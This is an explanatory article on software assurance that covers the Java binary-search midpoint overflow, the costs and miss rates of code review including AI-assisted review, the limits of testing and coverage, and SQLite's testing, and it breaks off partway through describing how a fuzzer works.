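# Code review, performance testing and red-teaming: what they cost, why they do not guarantee correct software, and how neural networks compare

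## What does it mean for software to be correct, and how is it checked?

Software assurance is the part of engineering that deals with evidence that a program will behave as required. This evidence matters most for infrastructure software (the operating systems, network code, compilers, cryptographic libraries and cloud services on which many other systems depend) and for the software that flies aircraft and spacecraft. Before such programs go into service, other programmers usually read them and testers run them. Hired attackers may also try to break them, and in some industries an authority has to certify them. These checks cost money and take time, and programs that passed them have still failed, sometimes after many years of normal operation.

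### Bugs, failures and specifications

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave wrongly on at least one possible input or sequence of events. A failure occurs when the running program visibly does the wrong thing. A bug can exist long before it causes a failure, because it has no effect until the input or sequence of events that triggers it occurs. *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, uses the word "fault" for a bug and notes that some faults never show up as failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls such a fault dormant. It also describes a stage between fault and failure, in which an active fault produces a wrong value inside the system that may or may not reach the outside.

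A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm. The *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, also includes weak security procedures and internal controls.

A program can be judged correct only against a specification, a statement of what it should do, because its code alone doesn't determine what counts as an error. Binary search, for example, is the standard method for finding a value in a sorted array (a numbered row of values). The program looks at the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats, so searching a billion elements takes about thirty looks. Bertrand Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* specifies that the program must return a position where the value sits or signal that the value is absent. If the array is unsorted, the program may miss a value that is there, but this is not a bug because the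 specification covers only sorted arrays. If the value occurs three times, the program may return any of the three positions and still be correct.

Suppose the array holds dated orders, and a clerk needs the first order from a given day but the program returns the second. The program is correct, but it is no use to the clerk. Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as showing that a product complies with each of its requirements, or "shall" statements, and validation as showing that it serves its purpose for its users in the setting where they will use it. Lecture slides from UC Irvine summarize Barry Boehm's 1984 definitions as two questions, "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

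The distinction matters because a system can fail either way. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a service departs from its specification, and also when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Checking against the specification cannot catch the second kind, because the specification itself is wrong. Software is therefore always correct relative to some specification, and a claim that a program is correct is incomplete without naming one.

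Assurance is the evidence and argument for trusting a system. NIST defines it as grounds for justified confidence in a claim, and adds that it normally applies to a specific set of claims. For example, evidence that a web service answers within a fifth of a second is assurance about speed, but does not show that the answers are right. NIST's *System Assurance* entry describes justified confidence in a much broader claim, that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, and none of the usual practices supports that claim by itself.

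### Six practices

In code review, people (or AI systems) other than the author read a program or a proposed change and look for mistakes. Functional testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the specification requires. This requires a way to tell right results from wrong ones, which testers call an oracle. *SWEBOK v4* warns that automating an oracle can be difficult and expensive. The oracle is trivial for binary search, where it only has to check the position returned, but not for a weather model.

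Performance testing runs a system under a known load to measure its speed, capacity and behaviour when overloaded. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail or to break its security. A penetration test is red-teaming with an agreed scope and end date. Certification is a formal finding by an authority or licensed laboratory that a product, or its development process, met a written standard. Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification under stated assumptions.

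| Practice | What it examines | How people count its cost | Strongest favourable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | The text of a program or change | Reviewer hours, plus the author's waiting time | These readers found no bug that they recognised |
| Functional testing | Results on chosen inputs | Hours to write the tests, machine time to run them | The program was right on these inputs |
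| Performance testing | Speed and capacity under load | Machine time and engineer hours | This system met its targets under this load |
| Red-teaming | A system and its defences, from an attacker's side | Engagement fee or staff days | This team, with this access and this much time, did not get in |
| Certification | A product and its development records | Laboratory fees and the hours spent producing evidence | An authority found that the product or process met the standard |
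| Formal verification | A mathematical account of the program, over all inputs | Dollars or working hours per line of code | The program meets this specification on every input, if the assumptions hold |

The last column gives the conclusion when a program passes the check. Meyer points out that a failed test is a proof, as valid as any in mathematics, that the program is incorrect. One array and one value are enough. Proving the program correct requires an argument that covers every array and every value, which even a million passing tests do not provide. Only formal verification has "every input" in its row, and its conclusion depends on the assumptions stated there.

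### The midpoint that overflowed

Binary search takes only a few lines of code, but programmers have made mistakes in it since they first wrote it. The first version was published in 1946, and the first that worked for arrays of every size appeared in 1962, according to Jon Bentley, who wrote *Programming Pearls*. Meyer's tutorial goes through several plausible attempts. One loops forever on an array of two zeros, another misses the only element of a one-element array, and a third reads past the end of the array.

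Bentley went further than most textbook writers. He proved his version correct and then tested it. Some twenty years later Joshua Bloch, who had written the binary search in Java's standard library, reported that Bentley's program and his own contained the same bug. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, traced it to the line that finds the middle:

`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Here `low` and `high` are the first and last positions still in play. The line is meant to compute their average, but it can fail because an `int` in Java is a whole number stored in 32 binary digits. There are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, patterns of 32 digits, and Java assigns half of them to negative numbers, so an `int` runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to the largest value gives the smallest, much as a car's odometer rolls over. When the sum of two positive `int` values exceeds the maximum, the result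 is therefore too low by exactly 4,294,967,296, which makes it negative.

A May 2004 bug report in the records of OpenJDK (2004), the open-source Java project, describes a search for the only 1 in an array of 1.1 billion elements. The 1 is the last element, and the rest are zero. At each step the middle element is zero, which is too small, so `low` moves to just past the middle while `high` stays at 1,099,999,999.

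| Step | `low` | `low + high` | `mid` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | −2,129,342,297 | −1,064,671,149 |

The true sum at step 6 is 2,165,624,999, about 18 million too large for an `int`, so the stored sum is negative, and so is its half. Java's code halved the sum by shifting its binary digits one place, which rounds down. The program then asked for element number −1,064,671,149, and Java stopped it with an error message containing that number. In the terms used above, the bug is the line of code, the wrong internal value is the negative `mid`, and the failure is the crash. In C, Bloch notes, the consequences are unpredictable, because the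 program may continue and use whatever is in memory outside the array. If an attacker could supply the array, such a bug might well be a vulnerability.

According to Bloch, the mistake went unnoticed in Java's library for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program.

Many people could have found the bug, since the code was public and Bentley's book was famous. Bentley explained the line as setting the middle to "the average of l and u", rounded down, and in ordinary arithmetic adding and halving does give the average. To see the bug, a reader has to consider that the computer holds numbers in 32-bit registers, which is easy to overlook when reading that line. Bloch was about as well prepared as a reader could be. He had attended Bentley's first algorithms lecture at Carnegie Mellon, where Bentley asked the new doctoral students to write a binary search and then went through the errors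 in one of their attempts in front of the class.

Ordinary tests missed the bug because the sum cannot overflow until an array has more than 2³⁰ elements, a little over a billion, which Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s. Even a tester with a big enough machine could have missed it. The table shows that in an array of 1.1 billion different values, the sum overflows only when the search moves right for the fifth time in a row. This happens for values in the last 34,375,000 positions, or one in 32, and searches for the other values in the array succeed.

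Java's maintainers afterwards added a test for this bug, *Big.java* (Buchholz, 2006), which is still among the source files of Java 25. It can search enormous arrays, but by default it uses arrays of 1,071 elements, on which the old faulty line works correctly, so the test would pass even if someone put the bug back. Buchholz explains in a comment that a proper test needs too much memory: 1.6 gigabytes for the most compact kind of array and 13 gigabytes for an array of objects.

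Proofs about loops usually rest on an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and that each pass through the loop preserves. For binary search, the invariant is roughly that if the value is anywhere in the array, it lies between `low` and `high`. The proof also needs `mid` to fall between them. The average of two mathematical integers always does, but in Java, adding two large `int` values can overflow and make `mid` negative. Bentley's proof was therefore sound only for an idealised machine whose integers cannot overflow. He had partly anticipated the problem. In his original 1983 column, quoted by Meyer, he called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked readers how they would prove the program free of run-time errors such as word overflow.

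One repair is to write `low + (high - low) / 2`, which is mathematically equivalent but never computes the large sum. Another, in Java, is `(low + high) >>> 1`, which treats the 32 bits of the sum as a non-negative number and halves it. Bloch wrote that he strongly suspected the repaired program was correct but did not know. His caution was justified, because the repair he first published for C and C++ still added two signed numbers, and the C standard does not define the result when such a sum overflows. Antoine Trux, a reader at Nokia, pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the post in February 2008, twenty months after publishing it.

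The first repair assumes that positions are never negative, which is true in Java because they start at zero. Some languages allow negative positions, and there the subtraction overflows if `low` is −2,000,000,000 and `high` is 2,000,000,000. The original line would have been correct if the specification had limited arrays to a billion elements, but Java's library set no such limit.

### Neural networks

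A neural network is also a program, but the part that people write is short and consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add. The network's output for a given input depends on the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Programmers don't choose the weights; a training procedure starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time, over a great many examples, until the outputs score well. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but they contain no line such as "take the midpoint" that a reviewer could check for mistakes. For a task like answering questions in plain English, nobody has a full specification of which answers are correct. People compare how well networks and ordinary software can be checked because networks now replace some of that software or run alongside it, and whoever has to approve them needs some idea of how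 much evidence is enough. A sceptic can argue that engineers can read and test conventional code and sometimes prove it correct, while a defender of networks can answer that the world already runs on conventional code whose correctness nobody has established.

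## What does code review cost, and what does it miss?

Code review needs only the program's text and a reader, so it is usually the first check on new code. It is expensive because the reviewers are programmers who could be writing code instead.

### The IBM inspection

Michael Fagan of IBM published one of the first formal procedures for code review in 1976, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. His inspection teams normally had four members: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator. The moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, scheduled the meetings, led them and wrote the report.

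The team began with an overview of the program. Each member then studied the material alone, with a checklist and a ranked list of the most common errors from recent inspections. At the meeting a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others asked questions. When the team recognised an error, the moderator noted its type and severity and the reader went on, because Fagan wanted repairs left until after the meeting. He advised against sessions longer than two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. The designer or coder then made the corrections and the moderator checked them. If more than 5% of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again.

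For operating-system code, Fagan allowed an hour of preparation for every 125 lines and an hour of meeting for every 150. At that rate, four people spend about 59 hours inspecting a thousand lines. Correcting the errors takes another 16 hours, which makes about 75 hours in total, or one for every 13 lines. Fagan argued that inspection saved money overall, because an error cost 10 to 100 times as much to correct in the second half of a project as in the first. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers finished a program of 4,439 statements in 46.5 working days, including the inspection meetings, compared with the 62 days that the company's estimating software had predicted.

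Inspections of that program's design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and testing found another 8. The acceptance test and the first six months of use revealed no more, so Fagan credited the inspections with finding 82% of the errors. In a systems-programming project, the share was about two thirds. Both percentages leave out errors that nobody had found by the time of the count. Aetna's total would not have included a bug like the midpoint overflow in Java's binary search, which went unnoticed for years. The inspections therefore found at most 82% of the errors in Aetna's program, and the exact share is unknown.

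### The review of a single change

According to *Modern Code Review*, a study of practice at Google by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), inspections were slow and required everyone to meet at the same time, which limited their adoption. Most organisations now use a web tool to review each change to a program separately, and participants can work in different places and at different times.

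Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, divide the process into six steps. The author submits a change, and the author or the tool picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers read the change and comment on particular lines. The author revises the code or replies, and there may be several rounds of comments and revisions. A reviewer then approves the change, and the author merges it into the main code. At Google, the author first looks over the "diff", which shows what the change adds and removes, along with warnings from automatic analysers. The reviewer approves the change with "LGTM", for "looks good to me".

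Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million such changes, made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. Over 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections, and half of the reviews finished in under four hours. This is a much lighter check than Fagan's. The early employee who introduced review at Google told the researchers that the main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand, rather than to find bugs.

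### Hours and dollars

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper from Microsoft by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports that developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes. The median change took about 24 hours to get all its approvals, and many took days or weeks. Developers move on to other work while they wait, and later have to remember what the change was about.

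Six hours of code review a week is 15% of a 40-hour week. In a team of 100 developers, that is the working time of 15 people. If we assume each developer earns $150,000 a year, review costs $2.25 million a year, before benefits and overheads.

Google's average was lower, at 3.2 hours a week, but the two numbers are not quite comparable. Sadowski and colleagues added up activity recorded in Google's tools and ended a review session after ten idle minutes. Czerwonka and colleagues took their six hours from a published survey, and people may overestimate how long they spend on a chore.

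The most recent figures come from July and August 2026, when AI was writing much of the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code.

| Figure | Hours a week | Share of a 40-hour week | Yearly cost for 100 developers at $150,000 |
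|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | 3.2 | 8% | $1.2 million |
| Microsoft, 2015 | 6 | 15% | $2.25 million |
| Newman and colleagues, 2026 | 6 to 10 | 15% to 25% | $2.25 million to $3.75 million |

The companies and methods in the table differ, so it doesn't prove that review time has risen. But in the 2026 survey, 56% of developers said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. Oversized changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. And 47% said they more often gave a change a less thorough review than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. Some authors could not explain their changes, because an AI had written the code and they had not looked at it closely. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those with heavy review loads may have been more likely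 to respond.

Other data support this. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 measurements by the vendor Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review time rose by 91% and the average size of a change by 154%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The paper's own survey of 239 practitioners suggests why. Respondents did not object to AI-written changes in themselves, but wanted a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for the code afterwards. Where these were missing, the reviewer had to supply the understanding that the author lacked.

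### Comments about bugs

Czerwonka and colleagues reported that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, an earlier Microsoft study by Bird and Bacchelli, found that developers reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that the reviews were less about defects than they expected. At Google, all 44 developers who answered a survey considered code review valuable in general, but when asked about one recent change, only two said that the comments had found a bug.

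The title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* doesn't follow from the 15%, however. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that this is the share of comments that identify bugs, not the share of bugs that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments on a program and 15 of them identify real bugs. The review caught almost every bug if the program had 16, but missed nine out of ten if it had 150.

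The post also says that at four comments per review, more than half of all reviews would contain a comment about a defect. That is slightly too high. Four comments at 15% each make an average of 0.6 defect comments per review, but some reviews would have two or more, so if the comments are independent, 48% of reviews would have at least one. Entropic Thoughts also quotes a rule from the research literature that a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes, for the first hour of the day and at no more than about 50 lines per ten minutes. At that rate, review takes little time for what it finds. But the rate doesn't show how many bugs remain, and measuring that requires somebody to know beforehand where the bugs are.

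### Studies that count the misses

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so part of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report possible problems.

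*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, reports a larger online experiment. The 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. Each participant received one of two versions at random. In both, the program failed to check what a user had typed.

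In the first version, the program pasted the user's text directly into a database query. A user could change what the database does by typing a fragment of query language instead of an employee number, a textbook attack called SQL injection. In the second version, employees could buy extra days of holiday, and the program multiplied the number of days by a price without checking that the number was positive. An employee who bought minus five days would receive money. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

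| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy, and recognizing the second flaw requires no knowledge of databases. But reviewers were far better at finding the one they had seen before. Several who found a flaw only after being warned said they had been checking whether the code worked and had not thought about attackers. The change also contained a bug unrelated to security, which 76 of the 146 reviewers found. The reviewers were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, so a team that knows its own program might do better.

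For the third study, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) started with 404,878 real reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They searched the comments for security terms and confirmed by hand 516 reviews in which someone had caught a vulnerability. They then traced 239 vulnerabilities discovered later back to the changes that had introduced them, and found 374 reviews in which one had been missed.

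Paul and colleagues used a case-control design, as medical researchers do when they compare patients who have a disease with people who don't. The sizes of the two groups depend on how the researchers searched, and neither group includes vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered, so we can't divide 516 by the total of 890 and conclude that reviewers catch 58% of vulnerabilities. The comparison can show how the groups differ. The researchers built a statistical model from properties of each review. Given one review that caught a vulnerability and one that missed one, the model could be used to identify which was which about 91% of the time.

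Reviewers were more likely to miss a vulnerability when the change touched many directories or the file had already been changed many times. They did better when the review took longer and when author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. To the researchers' surprise, people who had done more reviews missed more. Reviewers tended to catch mistakes visible within a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function or a wrongly calculated buffer size, but miss those that depend on distant parts of the program or show up only when it runs, including unchecked input, as in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

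### Why four reviewers are not four times as good

If one reviewer catches only half the bugs, a team can add more reviewers. Suppose four reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching any given bug. The chance that all four miss it is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in sixteen, so about six out of 100 bugs would get through.

The problem is the assumption that reviewers miss bugs independently. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 bugs are of a kind that none of these reviewers would recognise. Each reviewer still catches 50 bugs, but all of them come from the other 80, so a reviewer's chance of missing any given one of those 80 is 30 in 80, or 37.5%. Four reviewers together would miss all 20 of the first kind and one or two of the rest.

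| Reviewers | Bugs missed out of 100, if independent | Bugs missed out of 100, with 20 that nobody recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 |
| 4 | 6 | 22 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 20 |

With one reviewer the two columns are identical, so a manager cannot learn which column applies by measuring how well individuals perform. The experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests that the second is closer to reality. At the rates they found, four reviewers chosen at random would all miss the SQL injection 1.5% of the time and the negative number of days 39% of the time. In code with equal numbers of the two flaws, the team would miss 20% of them. Somebody who knew only the average catch rate, 43%, and assumed that reviewers miss flaws independently would have predicted about 10%.

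The midpoint bug in binary search is a more extreme case, because another reader with the same education would probably have missed it too.

Research has not settled how many reviewers to use. Sadowski and colleagues describe earlier work on several companies and open-source projects in which comments hardly increased beyond two active reviewers. The researchers concluded that two was the best number. At Google, changes with more reviewers did get more comments. Neither result measures bugs. It is clearer how much time extra reviewers would take. Google developers spend 3.2 hours a week on review, with a single reviewer for most changes. Using four would take each developer nearly 13 hours a week, about a third of their working time.

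It may be cheaper to change what one reviewer looks for. In the experiment, 20 of the 80 people who had missed the vulnerability found it after a one-sentence warning. But those reviewers knew there was something to find, and the same sentence at the top of every change would probably lose its effect within weeks.

### AI as a reviewer

An AI reviewer can read every change for little money, without being needed for other work. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when professionals use one. The researchers planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to errors of logic, in six small programs, each written in both Java and Python. Then 29 developers carried out 72 reviews. They did a third of these by hand, a third with a review by OpenAI's GPT-4 to refer to, and a third with a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers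 had written and presented as the work of an AI.

Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, both by hand and with GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% on average, so the developers using them had added little of their own. They kept 89% of the issues it raised, many of them minor, and concentrated on the lines it had marked. Developers working by hand commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those using GPT-4. GPT-4 had overlooked some serious bugs, including a conversion to base 16 that used base 8.

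The developers did not save time either. A review took 42 minutes on average by hand, 56 with GPT-4's help and 57 with the complete list, although the differences were not statistically significant. Reviewers who had the complete list usually reported everything on it, so a better AI would raise the share of bugs found, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4. A better AI may not fix the narrowing of attention, because that comes from how people behave when given a list. Two reviewers who start from the same AI review are also less independent of each other. Tufano and colleagues recommend reviewing the code before looking at the AI's comments.

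Benchmarks from 2026 test AI reviewers working alone. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a collection of 584 reviewed changes with known defects, the best systems caught about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, wrote useful comments 78.0% of the time but caught only 8.1% of the defects, so a team that judged it by its comments would overlook how much it missed. The benchmark is limited because an AI model wrote the reference reviews and the two openly documented systems could not run the code. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which follows 2,269 review tasks through successive rounds of correction, reports high rates of both false alarms and misses.

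AI reviewers did much worse on instruction files, which explain in plain language how a coding agent should work on a project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), two AI reviewers raised 3.9% and 3.2% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. In one case, a person had objected that a file referred to a directory that did not exist, and the AI praised the file for its correct folder structure. Such concerns depend on knowing the project, so these figures are weak evidence of how well AI reviewers find bugs that are visible in the code itself.

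Developers mostly like these tools. In the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of those asked said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said that it had made them faster. But people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the longest queues were the first to try it.

Running many AI reviewers at once brings back the problem of shared blind spots. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a vulnerability search in which more than 80 AI agents, some told to attack the others' findings, examined a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how a program responded to malformed ones. All the agents agreed that the flaw was real, but a single test on the running software eventually showed that it did not exist. If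 each agent had been independent and wrong half the time, 80 of them would have agreed on a mistake about once in 10²⁴ attempts.

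## Why can passing tests not show that no bugs remain?

A test on the running software can prove 80 AI reviewers wrong, but it shows only whether the software works in the case tested. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that programmers can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from a calculation about a computer his university had acquired, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

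The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could say in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could establish this while treating the multiplier as a black box. In *Structured programming*, a 1969 working paper, he argued that a proof of correctness should therefore depend only on the program's text.

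### Counting the inputs

Computers are much faster now, but they also work on larger numbers. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years, and a billion such machines working together would still need about 780 times the age of the universe.

Some programs are small enough to test completely. Rob Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes tests at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on a control algorithm already in service. Each processor core ran 320 tests a second. Ashmore calculated that a 32-core computer could, within a day, try every input to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags. Those 27 bits allow about 134 million combinations, which would take under four hours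 to test at that speed. If every test passes, Dijkstra's remark doesn't apply to this program, provided that the tests check the answers correctly and the test computer behaves like the one the program will run on.

The program must also have no memory of earlier inputs. If its behaviour depends on its last ten 8-bit inputs, there are 2⁸⁰ sequences to try, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 38 million years.

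Engineers also cannot solve the problem by testing each component of a large program separately until they are fairly sure it is correct. Dijkstra pointed out that the components' probabilities of being correct multiply. If each component independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a program with 1,000 components has a 37% chance of being correct, and one with 10,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

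### Knowing the right answer

Every test needs an oracle, a way to judge whether its result is correct, and using the oracle can take longer than running the test. Ashmore's rate of 320 tests a second included the time to check each result against an executable formal specification. Without that check, each core could run about a million tests a second. The 32-core computer could then run all 134 million inputs in about four seconds, but nobody would know whether the results were correct.

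Most programs have no such specification. Programmers can work out the expected results by hand, which limits how many tests they write, or they can use a weaker check. The developers of SQLite, a database engine that programmers build into other software, run 7.2 million queries on it and compare the answers with those of four other database systems. If the answers differ, at least one system is wrong, but matching answers could still be wrong because the systems may share a mistake, as Bentley's and Bloch's binary searches did.

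SQLite's developers also run their tests both with and without its optimisations (shortcuts that should make a query faster without changing the answer). If the answers differ, there is a bug, and the developers can find it without knowing the right answer. But this method misses any mistake that affects both runs equally. The weakest oracle (a way of judging whether a test passed) only checks that the program hasn't crashed. Automated testing relies on it heavily, and it works on almost any program.

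### Three measures of coverage

Since testers can't try every input, they often measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. Suppose a shop offers free delivery to members who spend $100 or more, and a programmer writes:

`if (member && total > 100) delivery = 0;`

The symbol `&&` means "and". The line contains one decision, made up of two conditions.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. One test, with a member who spends $150, executes every statement here. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce, so full branch coverage also requires a test in which the decision is false, such as one with a non-member who spends $150. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had left out the $100 condition.

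Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by requiring, for each condition, two tests that differ only in that condition and lead to different outcomes.

| Member | Total | Free delivery | Why the test is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | $150 | Yes | Statement coverage |
| No | $150 | No | Branch coverage; for MC/DC, shows that membership matters |
| Yes | $50 | No | For MC/DC, shows that the total matters |

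Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least 11 tests for a decision with ten conditions, compared with 1,024 to try every combination. The US aviation authority requires MC/DC for the most critical software on an aircraft.

All three tests in the table pass, and coverage is 100% by every measure. But a member who spends exactly $100 has to pay for delivery, because the programmer wrote `>` where the specification requires `>=`. MC/DC requires each condition to be true in one test and false in another, but it doesn't require a test at the boundary, which here is $100.

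Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the shop's free delivery excludes foreign addresses and the programmer forgot this, the program has no line about addresses, and the tests can still run every line. The missing check on the number of holiday days in the experiment by Braz and colleagues was a bug of this kind. Coverage also measures which code the tests run, whether or not they check the result. The three tests would still reach 100% coverage if they never checked the delivery charge.

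### Does higher coverage find more bugs?

To study how well tests find bugs, researchers need programs with many known bugs, and they usually add the bugs themselves. They make thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change such as a reversed condition, and count how many of these "mutants" a set of tests detects.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, did this with five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random sets from the tests that the programs' developers had written. Sets with higher coverage detected more mutants, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the sets in the same order. But larger sets tend to have higher coverage and also have more chances to detect a mutant. When the researchers compared only sets of equal size, the correlations fell, typically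 to low or moderate levels. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, they fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, they stayed between 0.46 and 0.85.

The stricter measures of coverage predicted how well tests found faults no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the MC/DC requirement in aviation might therefore raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their evidence for this is thin, because their randomly chosen test sets rarely reached very high coverage, while aviation requires 100%, and they measured a related criterion instead of MC/DC.

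*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes co-wrote, later criticized the method. It argues that holding the size fixed is unrealistic, because developers write tests to exercise the program and the number follows from that, rather than choosing a number first and drawing tests at random. Fixing the size can also distort the statistics in studies that take one real bug at a time. If nearly every test set of a given size detects the bug, detection barely varies, so its correlation with coverage will be close to zero however useful coverage is.

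Chen and colleagues studied 231 real bugs from Java projects. For each bug, they built sets of tests by adding a test only if it covered something new, and compared these with random sets of the same size. The sets chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the bug. However, when the researchers cut a set that detected the bug down to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller set often missed it. Coverage is therefore a sensible guide to which test to write next, and low coverage proves that the tests never ran part of the program, but 100% coverage is weak evidence of how many bugs remain.

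### SQLite

SQLite's developers have pursued test coverage about as far as anyone has. In May 2023 the library had about 156,000 lines of code and 92 million lines of tests, or 590 lines of tests for every line of code. Before a release, the developers run about 248 million tests. Some of these simulate a computer that runs out of memory. The first request for memory fails, then the test starts again and the second request fails, and so on until the operation finishes without a failure. The developers also work through a checklist of about 200 items by hand.

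SQLite's tests reached 100% MC/DC in July 2009, after what its developers describe as ten months of intense effort, begun when some makers of aircraft electronics were showing interest. The developers directly measure whether the tests send every branch instruction in the compiled program both ways. They say that in C this is very nearly the same as MC/DC, and they add extra checks for one kind of condition where it isn't. The two can also differ for a condition of the form "(A and B) or C", where three tests can send every branch both ways but MC/DC needs at least four. The developers call the work laborious and think it would probably not be cost-effective for a typical application.

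SQLite had been at 100% test coverage for five years when Michal Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, in 2014. AFL is a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs. For a while, fuzzers found many problems in SQLite. Most of the problems AFL found were failed assertions, where a condition that the developers had believed was always true turned out to be false in obscure circumstances. A fair number were crashes, and in a few cases SQLite computed a wrong result. The researcher Manuel Rigger later built fuzzers designed to detect wrong results, and found many more of them, mostly in corner cases.

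SQLite's developers think that pursuing full coverage can leave code vulnerable to fuzzers. Careful programmers add checks for situations that should never arise, but these checks create branches that no test can reach, so a 100% coverage target discourages adding them. SQLite keeps such checks and removes them only while measuring coverage. In the developers' experience, MC/DC makes code robust in normal use, while fuzzing makes it robust against attack. They still maintain 100% MC/DC but now use most of their testing computer time for fuzzing.

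### How a fuzzer works

In the early 1990s, Barton Miller and colleagues fed random strings to 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). But purely random input seldom gets far into a program, because most programs reject malformed data at once. AFL and its successors watch what each input makes the program do, and build on the ones that lead somewhere new:

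1. A programmer writes a harness, a short piece of code that passes an input to the part of the program under test, and usually supplies a few sample inputs.
2. The compiler inserts extra instructions that record which branches the program takes.
3. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection and changes it at random, for example by altering or deleting some bytes.
4. It runs the program on the changed input.
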